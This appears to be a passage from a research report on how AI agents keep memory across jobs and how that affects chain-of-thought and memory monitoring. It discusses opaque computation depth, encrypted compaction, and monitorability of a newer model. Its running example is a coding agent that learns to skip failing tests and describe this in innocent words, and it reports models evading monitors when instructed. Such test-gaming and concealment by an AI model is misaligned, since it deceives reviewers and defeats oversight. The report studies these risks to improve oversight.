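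Recurrent memories can also add less depth than the table suggests. In the DeltaNet family of designs, which includes the one LiveMem uses, every update is a linear function of the old state. Updates can therefore be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 131,072 updates take 17 rounds of several operations each instead of 131,072 steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give such models a moderately higher depth than a standard transformer. Even when the depth is low, an inspector still can't read what the state contains.

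### How the measure treats weight updates

Taken literally, the definition would give every trained model an enormous depth, because training carries information from a model's output back to its earlier layers without putting it into words. Sheffield and colleagues avoid this by treating training as something the company does to the model, outside the system whose depth they measure.

| What changes the weights | Does it add to NLS depth? |
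|---|---|
| Training between jobs, including after release | No |
| An agent writing code that trains or edits a model | No, as long as the change goes through readable text or code |
| Test-time training while the model works on a job | Yes, with each update |
| Test-time training that the model was trained in advance to exploit, as in Tandon and colleagues' method | Yes, and it should count even under a looser definition |

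Test-time training counts because it could let a model pass results from its last layer to its first through the weights. Sheffield and colleagues think it's debatable whether the simplest kind counts. They worry more about the last kind, because its initial training explicitly rewards the model for storing useful information in its weights during a job.

NLS depth therefore differs greatly between two similar ways of learning. A nightly save of opaque vectors can add 5,160 to it, while a nightly update to an adapter adds nothing, just like a nightly note in a text file. Cursor's updates every five hours would also add nothing. NLS depth measures how much step-by-step computation a running system can do between readable points, not how much the system has learned or how much of that a person could read.

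Sheffield and colleagues discuss excluding from their definition opaque loops that run very slowly, such as once a day or once a week. That would reduce the 1.9 million in the example to the depth of a single pass. They think fast loops are more worrying, but they keep slow ones in their main definition because it seems dangerous to train a model to keep storing and fetching information people can't understand.

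### What depth leaves out

Some computations add depth without adding any real ability to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescales small sets of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, and each rescaling adds 100 to the depth. Together they add 12,200 (100 × 2 × 61), which is most of the model's total depth. Each rescaling takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth.

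Depth also measures what a design allows, and a particular model may use far less. Feeding a hidden state back after every token, as the full-bandwidth transformer does, creates a very long opaque path. But in Wang and colleagues' brief test, three parallel passes nearly reproduced the KV cache, which suggests that their small model didn't rely much on the long path, though a larger model with more training might.

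A low NLS depth can be misleading too. Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought unintelligible without changing its NLS depth, because the measure depends on where the tokens came from and not on how the model uses them later. The measure also doesn't capture the full effect of opaque messages between agents. If each agent already reasons in vectors for a long time, letting a thousand of them exchange vectors adds little to the longest path but greatly increases the amount of computation nobody can read.

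Even a readable token is only a snapshot of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model that writes "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. A reader can see that the model changed its answer but can't tell why from the text.

### Lessons a model no longer has to state

Weight updates create a monitoring problem that depth doesn't measure. Suppose the coding agent has trained on months of approvals and now skips failing tests out of habit. It may write "Test fails, marking as skipped" and move on. A monitor looking for a plan to exploit careless reviewers would find nothing, because the agent has no such plan. Biddulph and Carroll's models learned through reinforcement learning to treat trusting users differently, and they very rarely mentioned doing so.

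Training can also teach a model to do in one forward pass the reasoning it used to write out. Sheffield and colleagues mention a method that does this deliberately to shorten the chain of thought. The model fits more of the work into the same layers, so its depth doesn't increase.

Researchers can measure how much a model can do this way by stopping it from writing any reasoning. In 2026, Gould and colleagues estimated the no-CoT time horizon of leading models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute put the horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

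The institute cautions that the newer figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training (contamination). Contamination would make the result less useful as a measure of reasoning, but it would also be an example of the problem for monitors, which have no reasoning to read whether the model recalls an answer or works it out without writing out the steps.

These measurements are also hard to standardise. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may not use its full ability when it has to answer at once, so the result can be too low. Finetuning it to answer immediately may teach it new abilities, which would make the result too high. The measurements also use competition mathematics, a very different task from deciding whether to skip a test.

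A monitor can still watch what the agent does. If an agent marks a test as skipped, the edit shows up in the list of changes whether or not the agent explains it. This works when the action itself is suspicious, but less well when only the reason for it is, such as when an agent picks the less thorough of two acceptable tests because it has learned that nobody compares them.

### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

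Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra at most lengths on Guan and colleagues' tests and some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap mostly closed for longer ones.

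Some differences between Astra and Sol remained. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion, though its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround that cheated as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider the wording clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Such wording would still make cheating hard to catch, for example if a coding agent called skipping a test "tidying up the test suite".

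Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this to flaws in the tests. Monitors that could read everything the model produced generally did worse. When OpenAI instructed the models to hide misbehaviour, Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol, but neither model could hide side tasks that required long reasoning. This last result supports the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text.

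The reason Astra became less monitorable is unknown. Sheffield and colleagues mention reporting that the model may be a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for Astra on the day The Information published its report. More of this monitoring doesn't help much where the chain of thought is empty, but OpenAI's monitors also check the model's actions.

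Responding to concerns about the architecture, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is compatible with a looped transformer, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. If Pachocki measures depth the way Sheffield and colleagues do, his statement rules out a model that feeds its hidden state back at every token, because that would multiply the depth by far more than two.

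Open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. They consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause, but that evidence doesn't show that it was.

Other explanations would fit the same evidence. Training that rewards brevity could shorten the chain of thought without any change in architecture, and so could better training that lets each forward pass do more. OpenAI writes that Astra seems to have both less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words, but this doesn't identify the cause.

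This uncertainty matters in practice for an agent that keeps training after release, because each update could shorten the chain of thought a little. The company could rerun a small set of monitorability tests on every version and watch for chains of thought that get shorter or leave more out. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might go back to an earlier version if monitorability drops during training, and a company could do the same with a deployed agent.

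### What a monitor gains from text memory

A chain of thought shows what an agent is thinking about the current task, and text memory can also show what the agent already knew when it started. Suppose the agent writes "Payment test failing again, handle it the usual way" and marks the test as skipped. That sentence alone reveals very little about why. If the monitor can also see that the harness just retrieved a note saying "Reviewers don't check skipped tests", the likely reason is much clearer. If the lesson were stored in an adapter's weights instead, the monitor would have only the agent's sentence.

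The monitor also gets a chance to notice the lesson before the agent acts on it again. If the agent reflects on its logs in text before writing a note, the monitor may catch it concluding that nobody looks at skipped tests.

So far the case for this rests mostly on argument. The depth calculations show that text memory doesn't give an agent extra room for unreadable computation, but not that a monitor with access to the notes catches more misbehaviour. Experimenters could test this by adapting the tests in which they change a prompt. They would put the skipped-test note in the agent's memory in half the runs, then compare a monitor that reads only the chain of thought with one that also reads the notes. Some runs should contain the note but no failing test, since otherwise the second monitor could score well by reporting an influence whenever it saw the note.

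Readable text can still mislead a monitor. An agent may ignore a note, as happened in the experiments on memory faithfulness, or follow it without mentioning it, as Astra did with the patients' opinions. The monitor could at least see from the notes what might have influenced the agent. But if the note reads "mark flaky tests as skipped to keep reviews short" and the chain of thought reads "tidying up the test suite", neither reveals the problem, though both are easy to read.

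Monitoring a model's chain of thought can make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to produce good-looking chains of thought may make them a less faithful record of how the model reaches decisions. Even if developers use a monitor only to find and fix flaws in training, doing so over many training runs could favour models whose chains of thought reveal less.

The same could happen to notes. If the company deletes every note that alarms the monitor, an agent that still earns approval for skipping tests may end up with notes that teach the habit in harmless-sounding words. The company can reduce this risk by keeping one monitor separate, so that its verdicts never affect which notes survive or how the agent is trained. If this monitor flags a note, the company should look for what taught the agent the habit instead of just deleting the note.

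## Whether cost and performance push memory out of text

Developers may stop keeping an agent's memory in text notes, which a monitor can read, if vectors or weights turn out to be cheaper or work better. Discounts for repeated text remove much of the cost of rereading notes, which weakens one reason to switch. Developers have better reasons to switch for lessons that many users share or that are hard to put into words. By late 2026, leading assistants still kept lasting notes as text, but some companies had begun to encrypt the information a model carries through a long job, so customers couldn't read it.

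### The price of rereading notes

Suppose the coding agent's notes are 20,000 tokens long, and the harness adds them to the context on each of 500 calls a day. The model then reads 10 million tokens of notes a day, which costs $40 at $4 per million input tokens, or 8 cents a call.

Providers charge less when the start of a prompt matches that of a recent prompt, because they can reuse its KV cache. OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, a page of API documentation, gives 30 minutes as the default lifetime of a cache entry. If the 500 calls are spread evenly over the day, they come about three minutes apart, so the entry would rarely expire between calls.

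Training the lessons into an adapter would avoid the daily charge but costs money up front. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 generated documents to implant one false claim. If each document has 500 tokens and output tokens cost $20 per million, writing that many documents costs $400. The number of calls needed to recover a training cost is

calls = training cost / (tokens of notes × price per token − extra serving cost per call)

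The table is based on the assumptions that training costs $400 in total and that serving costs nothing extra. It covers a range of prices because discounts differ between providers and models.

| Price of the notes | Cost per call | Cost per day | Calls to recover $400 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 8 cents | $40 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Half price | 4 cents | $20 | 10,000 | 20 |
| A tenth of the price | 0.8 cents | $4 | 50,000 | 100 |

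A compressed cache would give nearly the same result. At the average compression Eyuboglu and colleagues achieved, the notes would still take up as much memory as about 520 tokens.

These figures assume fixed notes, but a learning agent's notes change. If the company retrains every week, each version serves 3,500 calls and saves $280 at full price or $28 at a tenth of that price, both less than the $400 that retraining costs. Changing a line of text costs almost nothing, but the model then has to reprocess everything after that line. This gives developers a reason to add text at the end instead of editing existing text. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does this with its context wherever possible. Adding text at the end helps an inspector because old lines survive, but the agent may then read lines that contradict each other.

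Serving a separately trained model can also cost more than it saves. A server normally runs many users' requests together on the same weights, which is efficient. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on weight-based learning, points out that giving each user different weights loses this efficiency. At $2 an hour, a GPU that serves only one company costs $48 a day, more than the notes cost at full price. A small adapter is cheaper to serve because users can still share the original weights.

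Putting a lesson into weights recovers its cost faster when many agents need it. A thousand agents with the same notes would make 500,000 calls a day, and even at a tenth of the full price they would recover $400 in under three hours. Weights are therefore cheaper for stable lessons that many customers share, and text for one company's changing habits. The skipped-test lesson concerns one company's reviewers, so on cost alone it would probably stay in a notes file.

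### Where text runs short

Notes also take up space in the context window. HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post arguing that notes are enough for most work, gives the example of a model that has a million-token window and keeps half of it free for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. HunterJay considers this close to a worst case, since most notes could point to longer documents on disk. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

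Cost would become a problem sooner. With 500,000 tokens of notes, 500 calls a day would cost $1,000 at full price, or $100 at a tenth of that price. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that models also perform worse as the context grows. They add that a memory made of separate items either grows without limit or must be compressed so aggressively that it may lose critical information.

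An agent can keep a large text memory without reading all of it each time. A comment on HunterJay's post describes recursive language models, which treat a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The model searches the text with code and calls itself on the parts it needs. With GPT-5, the median cost was about the same as for reading the text directly, but the runs took several times longer. An inspector could also see from the agent's searches which passages it had looked up.

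Text also leaves information out. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts that AI systems will pass vectors back to themselves and store long-term memories as bundles of vectors. It estimates that passing on vectors instead of tokens could transmit over 1,000 times more information. But vectors computed from a text can't contain more about the past than the text does, so they mainly help by preserving inferences the model never wrote down, or details that a summary would drop.

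The same argument applies when agents pass work to each other. *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a short blog post, discusses LatentMAS, a method for agents to share vectors instead of messages. According to the post, leading companies will probably adopt the method if the reported gains in speed, accuracy and cost are real, but nobody seems to have studied how stable the vectors are when agents pass them on for a long time. A company would need to know this before relying on them as memory.

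Some skills may be hard to write down. An experienced programmer can often tell that a test is unreliable without being able to list the signs. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning from the context mostly recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones.

The essay describes an experiment that partly supports this. Researchers replaced some of a Llama 3 model's frozen layers with layers that update at different speeds while the model runs, then trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model had to learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that learned only from its context largely lost the first language when it was given the second. With three levels of updating layers, the model did almost as well as if it had learned each language separately. This shows that updating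 layers can retain more than a crowded context, but not that the languages were impossible to describe in notes.

### What keeps developers using text

A company can give its existing notes to a new model the day the model comes out. HunterJay imagines one version of Claude leaving its notes to the next, which then rewrites and shortens them. An adapter or a saved KV cache works only with the model it was made for, so the company would have to make a new one after every release. New models come out every few months, and the earlier calculation left out this recurring cost of the opaque forms.

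Text is also easier to debug, and easier to search when a customer wants data deleted. Weight updates can damage what a model has already learned, as they did in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Dorovatas and colleagues warn that moving memory into a separate neural network doesn't remove the problem, because that network can forget too.

A model that feeds its vectors back into itself is harder to train, because the software can't process all the words of a text in parallel, which leaves much of the hardware idle. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed in 2025 that this was why leading companies hadn't adopted the design. A training method from Wang and colleagues has since reduced the problem.

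Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue that text memory could also keep an early lead. If agents with text memory become good enough for jobs that take months, developers will build tools for text, find ways for agents to share notes, and rely on reading the notes to fix bugs. A company switching to storing memory in weights would then need a larger improvement to justify it. Subramani, Arike and colleagues see the same effect in chains of thought, where neuralese must offer a larger improvement because readable reasoning is commercially valuable.

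This argument probably holds better for tools and working habits than for the memories themselves. A developer can train a model on its old notes at any time, so the notes don't tie a company to text. The reverse is much harder, because nobody can reliably turn an adapter into a complete set of notes. Habits also offer limited protection. OpenAI uses chains of thought for monitoring, yet it released GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is less informative than its predecessor's.

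Improving text memory could also have a downside. Subramani and colleagues compare such improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models safe enough to release widely but probably also sped up the development of dangerous abilities. Better text memory could similarly hasten the arrival of agents that work alone for months.

### Whether notes are enough

HunterJay's case relies on text for the facts about a particular job and on the developer's next model for gains in general ability. The current model writes short notes that it always sees and detailed documentation that it can look up. HunterJay mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had discussed the idea on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

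HunterJay concedes that notes don't work very well yet. To write a good note, a model has to predict what information a new copy of itself would lack and how that copy would respond to the note. HunterJay suggests training models to do this by having a model finish a task and write notes, then giving a new copy the notes and another task. About 89% of the second tasks would be similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The reward would depend on how well the copies do, with a penalty for long notes.

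HunterJay has not tested this proposal and acknowledges that it could produce dense notes that people find hard to read. The length penalty could encourage private shorthand such as "handle payments the usual way". Even if systems kept their memory in text rather than in latent state or weights, that text could become much less legible.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that open-ended learning is impossible without weight updates. Dorovatas and colleagues similarly argue that a frozen model can't adapt when its environment changes fundamentally. Subramani and colleagues reply that an agent could replace an office worker without open-ended learning in Byrnes's sense. They also cite a Twitter poll in which most respondents expected the first such agent to learn through a database of text files, though the poll only measures respondents' opinions.

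Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and HunterJay is about which tasks matter. An agent that maintains a company's software needs facts about the codebase and its reviewers, which mostly fit into notes. An agent developing a new branch of mathematics over several years would need to build on thousands of its own results. This second agent would test Byrnes's claim, but HunterJay could answer that a new model would arrive every few months and learn the important results in training. Those results would then end up in weights anyway, although the developer would choose when to train on them.

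Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. An agent would learn quickly by storing new experience outside the model, and would occasionally update its main model's weights by training on the most useful parts. An inspector could then use the stored records to see what each update was for. But the plan also allows the agent to compress and forget the outside memory, which can consist of vectors. Developers who want this design to be readable would have to store the records as text and keep them after training.

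In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that research would make vector feedback worthwhile by April 2027, and that prediction is still open. By late 2026 researchers had made vector feedback easier to train, but Sheffield and colleagues still described opaque memory as something models might have in the future. Companies don't publish everything about their models, so one of them may already use it.

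### What companies had released by late 2026

According to Anthropic, Claude Code now writes some of its own notes in a file called MEMORY.md, including build commands, patterns it has noticed and mistakes to avoid. A new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. At about four bytes per token, that is at most roughly 6,000 tokens, so including the notes in 500 calls a day would cost up to $12 a day at full price. If the agent wrote down the skipped-test lesson, it would appear in this file in plain text.

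Companies differ more in how they handle compaction. Anthropic's API documentation, *Compaction*, describes a written summary that replaces the earlier conversation, by default once the conversation reaches 150,000 tokens. Anthropic publishes the instruction used to write the summary. It covers the state of the work, next steps and anything learned, but doesn't specifically mention the user's rules, which summaries often omit. A developer can replace the default instruction with one that includes those rules, or pause after the summary and add them back.

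OpenAI returns an encrypted item instead and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The new context contains every user message, followed by this item. The item replaces the model's messages, its reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Keeping the user's messages word for word should preserve many instructions that a summary would lose. But if the agent infers from a reviewer's response that nobody checks skipped tests, that inference would be inside the encrypted item.

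The item seems more likely to be an encrypted text summary than vectors, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't state whether it contains text. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a documentation-style passage that describes the item as preserving the model's "latent understanding", a phrase Vaughan also uses. The phrase could refer to stored vectors, or it could loosely describe a good summary. OpenAI's own guide calls the result a summary. In the example in its API reference, compaction produces 438 output tokens, including 64 reasoning tokens, which suggests that a model wrote something, though the numbers may be made up.

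A customer could look for further evidence by having one model produce the item and a different model continue from it. If the second model could answer questions about the first model's work, the item would probably contain text, since one model usually can't use another's vectors. A failure would be less informative, because OpenAI might not allow the two models to be combined this way.

xAI offers a similar service. Bifrost's *Compact context*, documentation for software that connects to several providers, lists OpenAI, Azure OpenAI and xAI as supporting encrypted compaction. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that reproduces xAI's documentation, gives the reasons for using it: a long conversation makes each call slow or expensive. Cost therefore already influences how much of the original record stays in the model's context.

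Codex can work without OpenAI's encrypted items. Vaughan describes a second method, in which the model writes a summary on the customer's side, and it works with any provider's model. Customers who want to inspect what an agent carries forward could choose such a method, though they may get worse results. But Codex also became less readable in early June 2026, when it began encrypting the instructions that a main agent gives to its helpers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history now shows a meaningless string where the task description used to be.

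Cursor is the clearest example of a company updating weights after release. It retrains Composer on users' interactions every few hours and gives all users the same new version. This fits the calculation that lessons shared across users are the cheapest to move into weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also predicted that weight updates would appear first where a company could compute them separately and spread the cost over many users.

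| Product | What it carries forward | Can the customer read it? | Can the company that makes it read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Notes in a text file | Yes | Yes, when a session sends them to the model |
| Anthropic's compaction | A written summary | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's compaction | An encrypted item | No | Probably, if it contains text |
| xAI's compaction | An encrypted item | No | Unclear |
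| Codex's instructions to helpers | Encrypted instructions | No | Probably, since they used to be readable text |
| Cursor's Composer | New weights | No | Only indirectly, through tests and tools for studying weights |

These products support HunterJay's view that text memory is useful enough to sell, but they don't show that it is enough for everything. Composer suggests that at least one company gets something from weight updates that it doesn't get from notes.

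### Hidden from customers or unreadable to everyone

A customer can read neither encrypted text nor neuralese, but anyone with the key can turn encrypted text back into words, so OpenAI could run a monitor on it. If the item contains vectors, decrypting it yields only numbers, and OpenAI would need the same imperfect tools as everyone else to interpret them. Vectors could also lengthen the opaque path through the computation each time the agent compacts its context, which a text summary wouldn't do even if OpenAI encrypted it.

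A company may have ordinary reasons for encryption. OpenAI already encrypts its models' reasoning, and a readable summary could reveal parts of it. Encryption also lets a provider offer zero data retention, which means it doesn't store a customer's data after answering a request. The customer keeps the encrypted item and sends it back with the next request.

This arrangement makes incidents hard to investigate afterwards. If the coding agent has been skipping tests for a month, the software company may still have the encrypted items, but only OpenAI has the key, and it has no copies of the items. OpenAI could have run a monitor while processing each request, but a later investigation would need both companies to cooperate.

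Outside testers face the same obstacle. Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models, lets them use a provider's own compaction or have Inspect manage the context. If they use OpenAI's compaction, they can't read what the model carried forward. They can read a summary produced by Inspect, but the model may then behave differently from the product that customers use.

*Session compaction*, a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, offers a partial remedy. The protocol connects agents to code editors, and the proposal would add an optional field for an unencrypted summary that the editor can show to the user. But the user couldn't check whether the summary matches what the model received.

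### Disclosing how a system remembers

Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track and report the NLS depth of their models, along with how far their architectures allow reasoning and communication in vectors. They cite *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, to support the concern that changes in architecture could make chains of thought much less useful to monitors. A company can calculate NLS depth before it trains a model, when it is still easy to choose a different design.

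Companies may object that this would reveal trade secrets. Sheffield and colleagues suggest giving the depth as a multiple of a well-known public model's depth, which reveals much less about the design. They also want companies to disclose training a readable model on the outputs of a high-depth one, because the readable model might inherit skills such as hiding messages in its reasoning.

The definition is also open to dispute. A company could have a model translate its vectors into long passages of text and back at every step, then claim that each passage is a readable point. Sheffield and colleagues rule this out because the training would turn words into a code for vectors, but someone has to judge whether a new design does the same. Under a simpler rule, any point where the model outputs only a few bits would count as readable. That would require less judgement, but a model that reasons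 in an invented vocabulary would also qualify.

A customer would learn little about deployment-time learning from depth alone, since weight updates between jobs don't affect it. Cursor could report a low depth for Composer and still change Composer's behavior every five hours. A more useful disclosure would also list everything the system keeps after a job, in what form, how often it changes, and who can read it. This would take little effort to write, but outsiders would have trouble verifying it without access to the company's systems.

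### Measuring and protecting readable memory

Subramani and colleagues suggest a benchmark for the interpretability of learning methods, an idea that relies on researchers' habit of improving whatever they can measure. If papers on new memory methods reported a readability score next to the task score, a method that gained two points on the task by making its memory unreadable would look less attractive. But a benchmark could draw attention to minor differences or reward notes that merely look clear. A score based on how well the agent's behaviour can be predicted from its notes would be harder to raise through good style alone, though it would take more runs to compute.

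Another option is to reword what a model writes and check that the model still performs as well with the new wording. Sheffield and colleagues discuss this test for chains of thought, with a second model rewriting each step to remove anything without a clear meaning for people. If performance stays the same, the original probably didn't depend on a hidden code. They don't make the test a requirement, because nobody can run it before training a model and even current models may not pass a strict version. Constant rewriting during use would also cost much more, because it makes the KV cache useless.

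Rewording would be much cheaper for notes. An agent writes a note once and may read it hundreds of times a day, so the company could pay for one rewrite and cache the result. But Sheffield and colleagues cite a study in which rewording moderately reduced performance, for example by removing words that express uncertainty. In a note, losing "probably" could turn a guess about reviewers into a rule. A weak rewriting model may also miss hidden content, and a copy of the agent might deliberately preserve it.

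### Keeping safety-relevant lessons in text

Developers can store different lessons in different forms. Subramani and colleagues suggest using prompt optimization for the updates that matter most for safety, and weight updates for the rest. A coding agent could learn the syntax of a new programming language through its weights, while anything it learned about approval, permission or oversight would go into a file that people check. This could limit the performance lost by keeping lessons in text, since prompt optimization often performs worse than reinforcement learning.

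Someone would have to decide in advance which lessons belong in the file. Skipping tests might look like a harmless way to save time, so an automatic filter could easily send that lesson to the weights. Even if the lesson goes in the file and someone later deletes it, the agent can learn to skip tests again if the company trains it on the same approved jobs. To prevent that, the company would have to remove those jobs from the training data or change the reward.

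Subramani and colleagues also describe a way to limit what a weight update can do, although they are unsure how promising it is. The company keeps the version it released and compares its predictions with the updated version's on every token. It sums the KL divergence between them and switches to the released version once the total exceeds a limit. In a variant, the updated version only writes brief general instructions, and the released version carries out the task. The company could then read the instructions as it would read notes.

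A limit on the total difference may still let a bad habit through. Suppose the released version would skip a failing test 1% of the time, and the updated version 90% of the time. If the choice comes down to one token, the KL divergence there is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8

A harmless difference in style of 0.001 per token adds up to 10 over an answer of 10,000 tokens. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary changes in style would therefore also allow the agent to skip the test.
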